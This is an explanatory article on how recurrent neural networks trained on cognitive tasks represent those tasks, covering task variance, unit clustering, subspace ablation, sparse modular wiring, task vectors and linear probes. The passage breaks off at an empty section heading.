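# Task representations in recurrent neural networks: how trained networks encode their tasks and how to find out

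## Recurrent networks, cognitive tasks and what it means to represent a task

A recurrent neural network is an artificial neural network whose units feed their activity back into one another at every time step. This feedback makes its response to an input depend on what came before, so it can hold a memory, weigh evidence over time or wait for a signal. Machine-learning researchers have used such networks to process speech and text. Neuroscientists train smaller ones on the tasks they give to monkeys, and treat the result as a model of a brain circuit. A network that performs fifteen tasks with a single set of connections must represent in its activity which task it is doing, what it has seen and what it will do next. Researchers who study task representations try to find out where this information is and what form it takes. Training a network is not enough to answer this, because a network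 can succeed at a task without anyone knowing how it works. *Artificial neural networks for neuroscientists* (Yang and Wang, 2020) describes a trained network as a prerequisite for understanding.

### The standard network

Most experiments in this field use some version of the same equation. In the form that Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) use in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, it is

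τ dh/dt = −h + σ(W_rec h + W_in u + b + ξ)

z = W_out h + b_out

The hidden state h is a vector of the activity of all N recurrent units at one moment. The vector u holds the inputs and z the outputs. The entry in row i and column j of the N × N matrix W_rec is the strength of the connection from unit j to unit i. W_in carries the inputs to the units, and W_out turns their activity into outputs. The vectors b and b_out are constant offsets, and ξ is random noise, independent for each unit. The activation function σ acts on each unit's summed input separately. A common choice is softplus, σ(x) = ln(1 + eˣ), which never falls below zero, is close to zero for strongly negative inputs and rises almost linearly for positive ones. Some networks use tanh instead, which ranges from −1 to 1. The time constant τ sets how quickly activity changes; *Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic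 dimensions* uses 100 milliseconds.

A computer simulates the equation in small steps of length Δt. Replacing the derivative with a difference (Euler's method) gives the update

h(t + Δt) = (1 − γ) h(t) + γ σ(W_rec h(t) + W_in u(t) + b + ξ(t)), with γ = Δt/τ.

Driscoll and colleagues set γ to 0.2, so each unit's next value is four fifths of its current value plus one fifth of σ of its summed input. If a unit's value is 1.0 and σ of its summed input is 2.0, its next value is 0.8 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 2.0 = 1.2. If the summed input stays the same, the value after that is 1.36.

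### One trial of a memory task

The network of Driscoll and colleagues has 20 inputs. One is a fixation input, which is 1 while the network should wait and 0 when it should respond. Four carry two stimuli in separate channels, or "modalities". Each stimulus has a direction θ on a circle and a strength A, encoded as the pair (A sin θ, A cos θ). The other 15 make up the rule input, which specifies the current task by setting that task's entry to 1 and the rest to 0. This code makes every pair of tasks equally different, so any similarity between tasks inside the network comes from learning. The network has three outputs, one for fixation and two for the sine and cosine of the response direction.

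In the task MemoryPro, the network has to remember a direction and later respond in that direction. The trial starts with a context period of 300 to 700 milliseconds, which other papers call fixation. During this period, the fixation input and the MemoryPro rule input are on and there is no stimulus. Then a stimulus appears for 200 to 1,600 milliseconds, for example at 90 degrees with strength 1, which makes its input pair (1, 0). A memory period, or delay, of similar length follows. When the fixation input drops to 0, the response period begins and the network should output 90 degrees. An answer within 18 degrees counts as correct if the fixation output did not fall below 0.5 too early. In the related task MemoryAnti, the stimulus is the same but the correct answer is 270 degrees.

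Each of these stretches is a task period, a part of the trial in which the inputs stay constant apart from noise. In MemoryPro, the context and memory periods have identical inputs: fixation on, rule on, stimulus off. Only the hidden state differs between them, so it must hold the memory of 90 degrees. The random durations keep the network from predicting when a period will end.

The network learns to do all of this through training, which reduces the loss L = ⟨m(z − ẑ)²⟩. This is the squared difference between the network's output z and the correct output ẑ, which the experimenter knows at every moment, weighted by m and averaged over outputs and time. The weight m is 5 in the response period and 1 before it, except during a grace period in the first 100 milliseconds of the context and response periods, when it is 0. Errors on the fixation output count double.

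To reduce the loss, the training algorithm uses the gradient, which measures how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, including effects that appear many steps later. Backpropagation through time computes this gradient by treating the network as a deep stack of layers, one per time step, all with the same weights. It runs the trial forwards, then passes the error backwards through the stack. Yang and Wang write out the key step for a linear network with its error at the end of the trial: the gradient with respect to the activity at time t is the transpose of W_rec times the gradient with respect to the activity at time t + 1. Going back k steps therefore multiplies by the same matrix k times, so the gradient can explode or vanish over a long trial. Suitable starting weights and architectures reduce this problem.

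### Batteries of tasks

The rule input matters once a network has several tasks to perform. Most later work draws on a battery of 20 tasks published in 2019, most of them familiar from experiments on animals. Driscoll and colleagues simplified its stimuli to make the networks easier to analyse. Their version cannot show two stimuli at once in the same modality, so it includes only 15 of the 20 tasks.

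| Family | In the 20-task battery | In the 15-task version | What the network must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go, or Pro | 3 | 3 | Respond in the stimulus direction: at once, on a signal, or from memory |
| Anti | 3 | 3 | Respond in the opposite direction, with the same three timings |
| Decision making | 5 | 0 | Choose the stronger of two stimuli shown together |
| Delayed decision making | 5 | 5 | Choose the stronger of two stimuli with a delay between them |
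| Matching | 4 | 4 | Compare a second stimulus with a remembered one and respond only if the pair meets the rule |

Task names differ between the two versions. For example, Dly Anti in the larger battery corresponds to MemoryAnti in the smaller one. Both decision families include context-dependent tasks, in which stimuli appear in both modalities but only one modality determines the correct answer. The same stimuli can therefore require opposite answers, depending on the rule input. In the matching family, some tasks require the network to compare exact directions, while others only require it to judge whether two directions fall in the same half of the circle.

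In the context-dependent tasks, training can also produce a strategy the experimenter did not intend. A network can ignore the context, weigh both modalities equally and still get close to 75% of its answers right. Driscoll and colleagues had to present these tasks five times as often as the others to prevent this. The loss specifies what the network should output but not how to compute it. Song, Yang and Wang (2016) make this point in *Training Excitatory-Inhibitory Recurrent Neural Networks for Cognitive Tasks* and give it as a reason to treat trained networks as a source of hypotheses about mechanisms.

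The 20 tasks are still a common test bed. *Leveraging Dale's Principle as an Inductive Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) trains each network on all 20, with ten random starting points per architecture. *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift* (2026) presents the tasks one after another to a 256-unit network and saves its hidden states after each task.

### The hidden state as a point in space

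A hidden state of 256 numbers is a point in a space with 256 axes, one per unit. During a trial, the point moves along a path called a trajectory. Nobody can plot 256 axes, so researchers look for a few directions that capture most of the movement, usually with principal component analysis. This method finds the direction along which the points vary most, then the perpendicular direction along which they vary most, and so on. It also works well on brain recordings. According to *Multiregion neuronal activity*, far fewer dimensions than neurons account for most of the variance in the firing of hundreds of neurons.

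In an invented network with three units, the hidden state at the end of the stimulus period in task A is (4, 4, 1) for a stimulus at 0 degrees, (2, 2, 2) at 90, (0, 0, 1) at 180 and (2, 2, 0) at 270. The average state is (2, 2, 1). Across the four stimuli, the units have variances of 2, 2 and 0.5, which add up to 4.5. Units 1 and 2 always have equal values, so the first principal component is the diagonal direction (1, 1, 0)/√2. The variance along it is 4, or 89% of the total. The second component is the axis of unit 3, which has the other 11%. The states do not vary along the remaining direction, (1, −1, 0)/√2, so they lie in a plane. The two directions that span this plane define a subspace.

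Suppose the same network also performs task B, in which two stimuli lead to the states (3, 1, 1) and (1, 3, 1). Units 1 and 2 vary in this task too, so both units serve both tasks when judged by task variance, which is how much a unit's activity varies across the stimulus conditions of one task. But the network's activity in task B varies only along (1, −1, 0), the one direction along which it does not vary in task A.

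Ablation, which neuroscience papers call a lesion, shows the difference. Suppose the output for task B depends on the sign of unit 1 minus unit 2, which is +2 for one stimulus and −2 for the other. Setting unit 1 to zero changes these values to −1 and −3, so the sign no longer separates the stimuli. This ablation also halves the spread of task A along its main direction. Setting the component along (1, −1, 0) to zero instead moves both states of task B to the same point, (2, 2, 1), and leaves the states of task A unchanged.

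A trained network can keep two tasks separate even when its single units look thoroughly mixed. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, trained networks on 11 tasks from the larger battery and looked for a double dissociation, in which one ablation impairs task A and spares task B while another does the reverse. They compared Anti with a decision task that shares no computation with it. In tanh networks, ablating the units that seemed specialised for each task gave a dissociation score of 0.00, and searching for a better grouping of units raised it only to 0.08. Ablating subspaces gave 0.37 when the directions had to be at right angles and 0.47 when they did not. In softplus networks, ablating units was enough to give 0.59. The pair was favourable, because two tasks with nothing in common should be the easiest to separate. The search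 for subspaces also relied on the correct outputs of both tasks.

Principal components rank directions by variance, not by their effect on behaviour. The output depends only on the part of h that lies along the rows of W_out. In a network trained on MemoryPro alone, Driscoll and colleagues found that the states for different stimuli spread at right angles to these output directions during the stimulus period, so the network could hold the answer without giving it early. They therefore plotted many trajectories on two principal components plus an output direction.

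### Decodable, used and explained

Saying that a network represents a remembered direction can mean that the direction can be decoded from the hidden state, that the network uses it, or that researchers know how the network computes with it. Each claim needs its own evidence. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) trace much of the disagreement about the word "representation" in neuroscience, computer science and philosophy to differences of this kind.

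To test whether a variable is decodable, researchers use a linear probe, which is a linear classifier or regression that predicts the variable from the hidden state. Success on trials the probe was not fitted to is evidence that the variable is decodable. The probe is kept linear because a sufficiently powerful decoder could read an object's identity from the retina, where the information is present but takes much more processing to extract. If a linear probe fails, the information may still be there in another format. Success can also mean very little in a multitask network, because the rule input feeds into the units throughout the trial and we would expect the task to be decodable anyway.

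As Baker and colleagues stress, decoding information from a state cannot show that the information is used, because a state can hold relevant information in a convenient format without affecting anything downstream. Yang and Wang describe a well-known case from 2013, in which monkeys watched moving coloured dots and judged either the motion or the colour, depending on a cue. Neurons in the monkeys' prefrontal cortex strongly represented the currently irrelevant feature, although it had little influence on the choice. A recurrent network trained on the task also represented the irrelevant feature in its activity but did not accumulate it over time.

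To show that a system uses the candidate activity, one has to change or remove that activity and see whether behaviour changes as the hypothesis predicts. Even a clear effect does not settle what the activity represents. Biologists have known for decades that the frog's optic tectum, a brain region, responds to small moving dark spots and mediates the snap at prey, but Baker and colleagues note that the format and content of its representation are still disputed. Damage to a set of units may also disturb several computations at once, so a double dissociation is better evidence than a single deficit.

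An explanation has to give the steps that turn inputs into outputs. Versteeg, McCart and colleagues (2026), in *Computation-through-Dynamics Toolkit*, separate three levels of explanation and illustrate them with a one-bit memory. The computation is the requirement that the output match the sign of the latest input pulse. The algorithm is a system with two stable states, in which a large enough pulse pushes the activity across the boundary between them. The implementation is how particular units and connections produce these states. A probe that recovers the sign of the last pulse shows that the sign is decodable, and pushing the state across the boundary and seeing the output flip shows that it is used. Neither result explains why there are two stable states, which requires an analysis of the dynamics, beginning with the fixed points, the hidden states at which the network comes to rest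 under constant input.

A model that reproduces the activity does not necessarily explain it, because a model can reconstruct activity almost perfectly and still have the wrong dynamics. Versteeg and colleagues cite work in which models with invented features often reconstructed activity better than models without them.

### Why small networks, and what changes with reward

These standards are hard to meet in a brain, where researchers record only a fraction of the neurons and can intervene only coarsely. In a small trained network, they can read and change every unit and weight. The 128-unit network that Driscoll and colleagues used for many of their 15-task results has 19,459 trained weights and offsets, counting all three matrices. The experimenter also wrote the task, so the right answer on a trial, such as 270 degrees in MemoryAnti, is known exactly, as are the facts the network needed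 to reach it. The drawback is limited realism, since these networks have no distinct cell types, their learning rule is not biological, and their inputs stay constant for long stretches, which seldom happens in the world.

A researcher has less to start from when studying an agent trained by reinforcement learning. At each step the agent receives an observation, chooses an action that changes its environment, and gets a single number as a reward. Training adjusts its weights to raise the total reward. The agent has no target output, and usually no rule input to identify the task. For some tasks, the correct answer depends on the agent. In Yang and Wang's example, a monkey may decline a difficult judgement and take a small, certain reward instead, so the best choice depends on how confident the monkey is. The experimenter knows the reward used in training, but the agent's learned goal, meaning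 whatever inside it determines which outcomes its behaviour is directed towards, may be different.

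## Measuring which units serve which tasks

A multitask network receives a rule input, but its training doesn't assign particular units to particular tasks. Each task could end up with its own units, every unit could take part in every task, or the result could lie somewhere in between. The 2019 paper that introduced the 20-task battery also introduced a simple way to measure this from single units. Researchers still use it, including some who disagree about what it shows.

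### Task variance and unit clusters

The group trained networks of 256 softplus units on all 20 tasks, mixing the tasks at random. To analyse a trained network, they switched off its internal noise and ran each task under many stimulus conditions, such as directions all around the circle. At each moment they computed the variance of a unit's activity across the conditions. They then averaged these variances over the trial, leaving out the fixation period before the first stimulus. The result is the task variance of unit i in task A:

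TV_i(A) = average over j and t of [h_i(j, t) − h̄_i(t)]²

Here h_i(j, t) is the unit's activity at time t in condition j, and h̄_i(t) is its mean over all conditions at that time. Suppose a unit's activity in four conditions of task A is 0.2, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.8 throughout the trial. The mean is 0.5 and each value differs from it by 0.3, so the task variance is 0.09. If the values in task B are 0.4, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.6, the task variance there is 0.01.

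Task variance measures how much a unit's activity depends on the stimulus, or on a response that the stimulus determines. It does not measure the form of that dependence, so two units that prefer opposite directions can have the same task variance. A unit that responds only to the rule input, or only tracks elapsed time, behaves identically in every stimulus condition, so its task variance is zero even though it would be the plainest representation of the task itself. Task vectors, which average the hidden state over stimulus conditions, can detect such a unit.

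Each unit had 20 task variances, and the group discarded units whose variances added up to less than 0.001. They divided each remaining unit's values by its largest one, so that strongly and weakly active units with the same profile would look alike. They then sorted the units into k clusters of similar members with the k-means algorithm, trying every k from 2 to 30 and keeping the one with the best silhouette score. For a single unit, this score is 1 − d_intra/d_inter, where d_intra is its average distance from the other members of its cluster and d_inter is its average distance from the nearest other cluster. For example, a unit with distances of 0.2 and 0.8 scores 0.75.

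The example network had about 15 clusters. The group ablated each one by setting all outgoing weights of its units to zero, then tested the network on all 20 tasks. One cluster served the Anti family of tasks. Two others served decision tasks, one for each stimulus modality. The activity of another cluster varied both in tasks that present two stimuli together and in tasks that separate them by a delay, which suggests that the network uses the same units to compare stimulus strengths in both cases. The clusters thus corresponded more to processes shared by several tasks, such as reversing a direction, than to individual tasks.

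### Comparing two tasks unit by unit

To compare a pair of tasks, the group defined the fractional task variance, or FTV, of each unit:

FTV(A, B) = (TV_A − TV_B) / (TV_A + TV_B)

The FTV runs from −1, for a unit that varies only in task B, to +1, for a unit that varies only in task A. The unit in the example above has an FTV of (0.09 − 0.01)/(0.09 + 0.01) = 0.8, so it serves mainly task A. A unit with variances of 0.0009 and 0.0001 would also have an FTV of 0.8, which is one reason to exclude nearly silent units first.

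Twenty tasks make 190 pairs, and each pair has its own distribution of FTV values over the units. The group informally sorted these distributions into five types. In the table, DM 1 is the task of choosing the stronger of two stimuli in the first modality, and Dly DM 1 adds a delay between them. Ctx DM 1 and Ctx DM 2 are the context-dependent versions, in which only the first or only the second modality counts. DMC and DNMC are the matching tasks in which the network compares which half of the circle each stimulus falls in. It responds to a match in DMC and to a mismatch in DNMC.

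| Relation | Example pair | Distribution of FTV | Use of units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disjoint | Anti, DM 1 | Peaks at both ends, little between | Mostly separate units |
| Inclusive | DM 1, Dly DM 1 | Strongly skewed to one side | No unit serves DM 1 without also serving Dly DM 1 |
| Mixed | DM 1, Ctx DM 1 | One broad peak around zero | Overlapping units |
| Disjoint-equal | Ctx DM 1, Ctx DM 2 | Peaks at both ends and at zero | A private group for each task and a shared group |
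| Disjoint-mixed | DMC, DNMC | Many units at the ends, the rest spread out | Many private units, others shared unequally |

The disjoint-equal pair, Ctx DM 1 and Ctx DM 2, led the researchers to a circuit. They put units in group 1 if Ctx DM 1 contributed more than 90% of their combined variance across the two tasks (an FTV above 0.8), in group 2 if it contributed less than 10%, and in group 12 if it contributed between 40% and 60%. Ablating group 1 left the network unable to perform Ctx DM 1 but able to perform its other tasks, and ablating group 2 did the same for Ctx DM 2. Ablating group 12 reduced performance on all the decision tasks.

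The connection weights explained this pattern. Stimuli in modality 1 strongly drive group 1 but not group 2. Each group excites itself and inhibits the other, and both feed into group 12. In Ctx DM 2, where modality 1 is irrelevant, the rule input inhibits group 1, so its units fall silent. Groups 1 and 2 therefore select the evidence, and group 12 is critical for the decision. This analysis depended on the network having clusters. For networks without them, the researchers recommended methods that treat the whole population as one dynamical system.

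### Why some networks form clusters and others do not

To see how general the clusters were, the group trained 256 networks, one for each combination of four activation functions, two architectures, two kinds of starting weights, four strengths of weight penalty and four strengths of activity penalty. The activation function mattered most. ReLU units output zero for negative inputs and the input itself for positive ones, so their output has no upper limit, and neither does that of softplus units. More than 80% of the networks with either of these units formed more than five clusters. About 80% of the networks with saturating units, which used tanh or a version of tanh cut off below zero, had two clusters.

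Two is the smallest number of clusters the procedure could return, so this result may mean that the units formed no clusters. The result for saturating units also comes only from gated networks, in which learned gates control how quickly each unit changes. The group had to use these because no standard recurrent network with either kind of saturating unit learned all 20 tasks. Gated networks with softplus or ReLU units did form clusters, so gating alone does not explain the difference, and the group did not identify the cause.

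One possible explanation is that the activity of softplus and ReLU units cannot go below zero. In *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024) worked out when such units should specialise in a linear network that has to encode several variables with as little activity as possible. A unit that encodes a variable with negative values needs a constant offset to stay above zero, and the offset uses energy in proportion to its square.

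Suppose two variables each range from −1 to 1, and the penalty is the sum of the units' squared offsets. Two specialised units need an offset of 1 each, so their penalty is 1² + 1² = 2. A mixed unit that adds the variables needs an offset large enough for their lowest sum. If both variables can be −1 at once, that offset is 2 and the penalty is 4, so specialised units have the lower penalty. If one variable is always 0 when the other is not, the sum never falls below −1, so the mixed unit needs an offset of only 1 and has the lower penalty, 1.

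Whether units specialise therefore depends on which extreme values occur together, and units can specialise even when the variables are not statistically independent. In one test by Dorrell and colleagues, removing a single data point changed the best code from specialised to mixed. They found similar trends in nonlinear networks, where removing extreme combinations from the training data caused much more mixing than adding correlations that kept those combinations. So two networks could perform the same computation but differ in unit specialisation because they had seen different ranges of stimuli. The theory does not transfer directly to the 20-task battery, though, because it concerns variables that a network must encode together, and the battery presents one task per trial.

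The floor at zero also can't fully explain the results from the 256 networks, because the cut-off version of tanh has the same floor and still produced few clusters. Saturation doesn't work as a general explanation either. Tolmachev and Engel (2025), in *Single-unit activations confer inductive biases for emergent circuit solutions to cognitive tasks*, trained 100 networks for each of six designs and compared the best 50 of each. On a context-dependent decision task, networks with sigmoid units, which saturate at both ends, resembled ReLU networks. In both, many units lay along the arms of a cross when the researchers plotted them by selectivity. Most tanh units fell into one central mass, with a few far outside it.

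Tolmachev and Engel then fitted small circuit models to the ten best networks of each design and found that the mechanism differed too. ReLU and sigmoid networks inhibit the nodes that carry the irrelevant stimulus, much like the circuit with groups 1, 2 and 12. Tanh networks push those nodes so far into saturation that further input has no effect. The activation function can therefore change the computation as well as how single units look. The comparison with the earlier networks is indirect, because those learned 20 tasks and these learned a single context-dependent task, but it suggests that "saturating units do not cluster" is too simple a rule.

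### Modules that do not line up with units

A network without unit clusters may still have modules, as the invented three-unit network from the previous section shows. Its units have variances of 2, 2 and 0.5 in task A and 1, 1 and 0 in task B. Units 1 and 2 both have an FTV of (2 − 1)/(2 + 1) = 0.33, so they look mixed. But the same hidden states look perfectly disjoint when measured along the diagonals of the plane that these two units span. Along (1, 1, 0)/√2, the variance is 4 in task A and 0 in task B, for an FTV of +1. Along (1, −1, 0)/√2, it is 0 in task A and 2 in task B, for an FTV of −1.

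FTV depends on the choice of axes, while the distances and angles between hidden states do not. As a control, the 2019 study multiplied the activity of its softplus networks by a random rotation matrix, which preserves those distances and angles. The FTV distributions changed clearly, so the clusters in those networks reflect a real alignment between tasks and units. When FTV shows no clusters, the tasks may still occupy separate directions that each run across many units.

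Saha and colleagues built a test for this possibility. They multiply the hidden state by a matrix Q and divide the result into a block for task A, a block for task B and a remainder. They try three kinds of matrix:

- A permutation only reorders the units, so each block is a set of units.
- An orthogonal matrix rotates the space, so the blocks are subspaces at right angles to one another.
- An invertible matrix may also stretch and shear the space, up to a limit, so the subspaces can lie at other angles.

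Every permutation matrix is orthogonal and every orthogonal matrix is invertible, so each search includes all the solutions allowed by the stricter search before it.

To find Q, the researchers keep the trained network fixed and collect its hidden states on both tasks. They train Q together with two linear readouts, one per task, each of which must produce the correct output for its task from its own block alone. Then they run the network on 500 new trials per task. At every time step they apply Q, set one block to zero, transform the result back into a hidden state and let the network continue.

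They score the outcome with a double dissociation index:

DDI = max(0, min(S_A, S_B) − max(C_A, C_B))

S_A is the accuracy lost on task A from ablating task A's own block, and C_A is the accuracy lost on task A from ablating task B's block. S_B and C_B are the same quantities for task B. The index is positive only if the smaller intended loss (S_A or S_B) exceeds the larger side effect (C_A or C_B).

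Saha and colleagues also applied the test to ten tanh networks trained to judge either motion or colour, as in the monkey experiment from 2013. The intact networks were right on 87.2% of trials in both contexts. Ablating the motion block lowered accuracy to 50.8% on motion and 83.6% on colour. Ablating the colour block lowered it to 84.6% on motion and 55.8% on colour. Subtracting the larger side effect from the smaller intended loss gives an index of 0.314 − 0.036 = 0.278 for these averages. That is close to the maximum, because guessing between two answers gives 50% accuracy, so the largest possible loss is about 0.37. Indices from different tasks therefore can't be compared directly. Only the invertible maps worked in these networks, while permutations and rotations scored near zero.

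In the multitask networks, the researchers compared Anti and DM 1, the pair of tasks usually used as an example of a disjoint pair. Unlike the 2019 group, they succeeded in training standard tanh networks, which reached over 95% accuracy on each of 11 tasks. They computed FTV at the end of the stimulus period instead of averaging over the trial.

| Measure for Anti and DM 1 | Softplus networks | Tanh networks |
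|---|---|---|
| Absolute FTV | 0.74 | 0.39 |
| Units with absolute FTV above 0.5 | 74% | 30% |
| DDI, units chosen by FTV | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| DDI, orthogonal | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| DDI, invertible | 0.70 | 0.47 |

Almost a third of the units in the tanh networks looked specialised by FTV, but ablating them harmed the other task just as much. The search for a map evidently does not always find the best one. In the softplus networks, invertible maps scored 0.70 and rotations scored 0.73, but every rotation is an invertible map, so the best invertible map should score at least as well as the best rotation.

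### What a trained decomposition can prove

Since the method trains Q to separate two tasks, it might create the separation it measures. Saha and colleagues checked this in the motion and colour networks. For each learned map, they tried 100 random maps that stretched the space by the same amounts but in different directions, and these had an average index of 0.0009. Maps trained on shuffled correct answers averaged 0.010, while those trained on the unshuffled answers averaged 0.261. A double dissociation therefore requires the network to already contain directions that matter for one judgement and hardly at all for the other, because the method's flexibility alone does not produce one.

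The researchers would not have found these directions by looking only at how well activity predicted the signals. They also used regression to find the single axis along which activity best predicted the motion signal, and another for the colour signal. These axes accounted for about three quarters of the variance in the signals, but removing either one changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. The separation became strong only with subspaces of about 15 dimensions, out of 256.

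A high index shows that changing certain directions of activity can disrupt either task while largely sparing the other. It does not show that the network uses those two blocks as components of its computation. The researchers searched specifically for a map that separated these two tasks, and every 100 rounds of training they saved the map if it beat the previous best on a rough measure of selective damage. The result is the best separation they found, and searching with a different pair of tasks could divide the same space differently. With an invertible map, the activity removed by an ablation also depends on how the map defines the other blocks. Even if two maps give the block for task A identical values, setting that block to zero could remove different activity under each map.

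In the motion and colour networks, ablating the units outside the two blocks also lowered accuracy, to about 72% in both contexts. Those units therefore hold some of what the network needs for both judgements, or a redundant copy of it.

A low index is even harder to interpret. For DM 1 paired with either Dly DM 1 or Ctx DM 1, the best index across all the subspace sizes and stretching limits the researchers tried was 0.05 in softplus networks and 0.00 in tanh networks. But Dly DM 1 requires the same comparison as DM 1 plus memory, so if the network uses one mechanism for both comparisons, destroying DM 1 must also damage Dly DM 1. The circuit with groups 1, 2 and 12 has the same property. Removing group 1 destroys Ctx DM 1 and spares DM 1, but removing the shared group 12 damages both. A network can thus have separate parts and still score zero because two tasks share one of them. The double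 dissociation test detects independent tasks, so detecting reusable components requires another test.

### Sparse networks and modular wiring

Modularity can also appear in the connections. Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*, asked whether a network that must use few connections will divide them between tasks. Their main network has three hidden layers of 300 ReLU units and no recurrent connections. It receives two seven-bit binary numbers, a and b, and simultaneously computes a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b) in separate groups of outputs.

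During training, the researchers added a penalty on the absolute size of the weights. This penalty pulls every weight towards zero with the same force, whatever its size, so unneeded weights vanish. A penalty on squared weights pulls less as a weight shrinks, so it leaves many small ones. After training, the researchers removed each weight in turn and measured how much the output for each of the five tasks changed. For each task, they selected the most influential quarter of the weights in each matrix, leaving out any with practically no influence. They then deleted all the other weights and tested what was left.

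Without the penalty, the selected weights only partly preserved performance on their own task. A mild penalty improved this considerably. A penalty five times as strong left far fewer weights in each selection and kept accuracy on the selected task close to that of the full network. The researchers also scored how strongly each weight's influence was concentrated on a few tasks. In the deepest of the three hidden layers, the median score after training rose from 0.277 without a penalty to 0.883 with the stronger one. The first layer remained largely shared across tasks. Squared penalties gave larger selections, lower accuracy and less specialisation. Task-selective sets of weights also appeared in a small transformer.

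Shi and colleagues then reused the selected parts, which is closer to a test for shared components. They fed the output of the addition part, together with a, into the multiplication part to compute a(a + b). In a second arrangement, they computed a² and ab separately and added the results. With the two strongest penalties, both arrangements were at least as accurate as the full network on a(a + b), without further training. Reuse also worked without any penalty, but the parts were much larger. Sparsity therefore makes the parts compact but is not necessary for reusing them.

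Selectivity was modest in some conditions. When the researchers gave one task extra weight in training, a part's relative accuracy on its own task exceeded its average on the other four by 0.16 to 0.19 at best. They score accuracy bit by bit, so even a useless part gets many bits right, which shrinks these differences. A more basic limit is that the five tasks have separate outputs and the network never has to choose between them. These experiments therefore do not test what a recurrent network with a rule input has to do, which is to use the same weights to produce different responses to the same stimulus, depending on the rule. Removing one weight at a time can also miss pathways that back each other up.

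Evidence from recurrent networks is less consistent. In the 256 networks from 2019, penalties on absolute weights had little effect on the number of unit clusters, although a network might divide its weights between tasks without dividing its units. *Growing Brains* reports a stronger effect from a training method that arranges units in space and favours short connections. On compositional tasks, units with similar functions also became neighbours and connected to one another, and the method balanced performance and sparsity better than a penalty on absolute weights. Recurrent networks also become more modular when they learn several tasks, together or incrementally, than when they learn one, according to *Task-structured Modularity Emerges in Artificial Networks and Aligns with Brain Architecture*.

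The architecture can have a similar effect. *Leveraging Dale's Principle as an Inductive Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks* studies networks in which each unit's outgoing recurrent weights are either all positive or all negative, with the sign learned during training. On the 20 tasks, these networks had more near-zero weights than ordinary ones, and their connections fell more clearly into groups. In a simpler two-choice task, the units that preferred each choice excited their own group and inhibited the other.

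The grouping score in that work measures the pattern of connections, and no ablation shows that the groups on the 20 tasks do different jobs. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2021) varied how densely the modules of a simple network were connected to each other and found that they specialised in function only when the separation was extreme. Even fairly strong modularity in the wiring may therefore not indicate which part of a network performs which task.

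## Decoding the task from the activity of the whole population

Task variance misses any activity that is the same for every stimulus, such as a steady signal of the current task. To capture this activity, the 2019 group averaged the hidden state near the end of the stimulus period over each task's stimulus conditions. By then, activity had settled, and the network must have processed the stimulus as the rest of the task requires. The average for each task, called the task vector, is a single point in the 256-dimensional space.

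### Steps between tasks

The task vectors of the 20 tasks were all distinct. The change in task vector from Go to Dly Go, which adds a memory delay, was very similar to the change from Anti to Dly Anti. The change from Ctx DM 1 to Ctx DM 2 also resembled the change between the delayed versions of those tasks. Both similarities appeared in many independently trained networks.

Suppose a network with three units has the task vectors (1, 1, 1) for Go, (1, 3, 1) for Dly Go, (3, 1, 1) for Anti and (3, 3, 1) for Dly Anti. The difference between Dly Go and Go is (0, 2, 0), and so is the difference between Dly Anti and Anti. The vector for Dly Anti can therefore be computed from the other three as Anti + (Dly Go − Go) = (3, 1, 1) + (0, 2, 0) = (3, 3, 1). Such a representation is compositional because each task's vector is a sum of parts shared with other tasks.

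The group showed the pattern on plots of the top two principal components. Four points can span three dimensions, so a two-dimensional plot can make an irregular arrangement look like a parallelogram. The group's behavioural test is stronger evidence than these plots.

### Combining rule inputs

The group set the rule units for Anti and Dly Go to +1 and the one for Go to −1, giving the combination Anti + (Dly Go − Go), instead of switching on a single rule unit. The networks performed Dly Anti well with this input but failed with Anti alone or Anti + Dly Go. For Ctx Dly DM 1, the best combination was Ctx Dly DM 2 + (Ctx DM 1 − Ctx DM 2), again as the task vectors would suggest.

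This can work because rule inputs reach the recurrent units through the term W_in u in the network equation, so their effects add up before the activation function applies. If w(A) is the column of W_in for the rule unit of task A, the combination sends the recurrent units w(Anti) + w(Dly Go) − w(Go). When this sum is close to w(Dly Anti), the units receive nearly the same input as under the normal rule, so their activity and the network's output should also be nearly the same. The rule weights had roughly this structure. Combinations also worked in networks where each rule was a pattern across 20 rule units.

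The matching tasks were an exception. DMS and DNMS are like DMC and DNMC, except that the network must compare exact directions instead of halves of the circle. By the same arithmetic, DMC + (DNMS − DNMC) should produce DMS, but the network could not perform DMS with this input. The networks had therefore learned only some of the additive relations between their tasks. The networks had also been trained on Dly Anti, so the successful test shows only that a combination of rule inputs can replace a familiar one.

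### Training a linear probe

A linear probe makes a prediction for each trial, unlike a task vector, which is an average. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the hidden state during the memory period shows which half of the circle the stimulus was in. The researcher runs several hundred trials, saves the hidden state h at the same moment in each, and labels it +1 for one half or −1 for the other. The researcher then trains the probe by looking for weights w and an offset b that make the sign of w·h + b match the label as often as possible.

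A probe's high accuracy on its training trials is weak evidence that the network encodes the variable being decoded. In a space with N dimensions, a linear classifier can fit any labelling of N + 1 points unless they all lie in one hyperplane. With 256 units and 200 trials, it could fit random labels perfectly. Researchers therefore have to test the probe on whole trials that it wasn't trained on. Hidden states from neighbouring moments in a trial are almost identical, so splitting a trial would put near-copies of the training data in the test set.

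A probe that scores well on new trials still needs controls. One control is to shuffle the labels across trials and retrain the probe. Its accuracy should fall to chance; if it doesn't, information has leaked from the training trials into the test. Another is to probe an untrained network with the same architecture. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained feedforward networks to report the value of a single input, among other things. A linear probe recovered that value with at least 98% accuracy from the last hidden layer of an untrained network, so decoding it from the trained network would not have been evidence of learning.

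The researcher should also train a probe on the raw input. This control is more informative for the remembered stimulus than for the task, which the probe can read directly from the rule input. The stimulus input is off during the memory period, so a probe on the current input should perform at chance, and if a probe on the hidden state succeeds, the network must have retained information about the earlier stimulus. An untrained recurrent network can also retain its input briefly, so a probe on an untrained network is needed here too.

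### Decodable but unused

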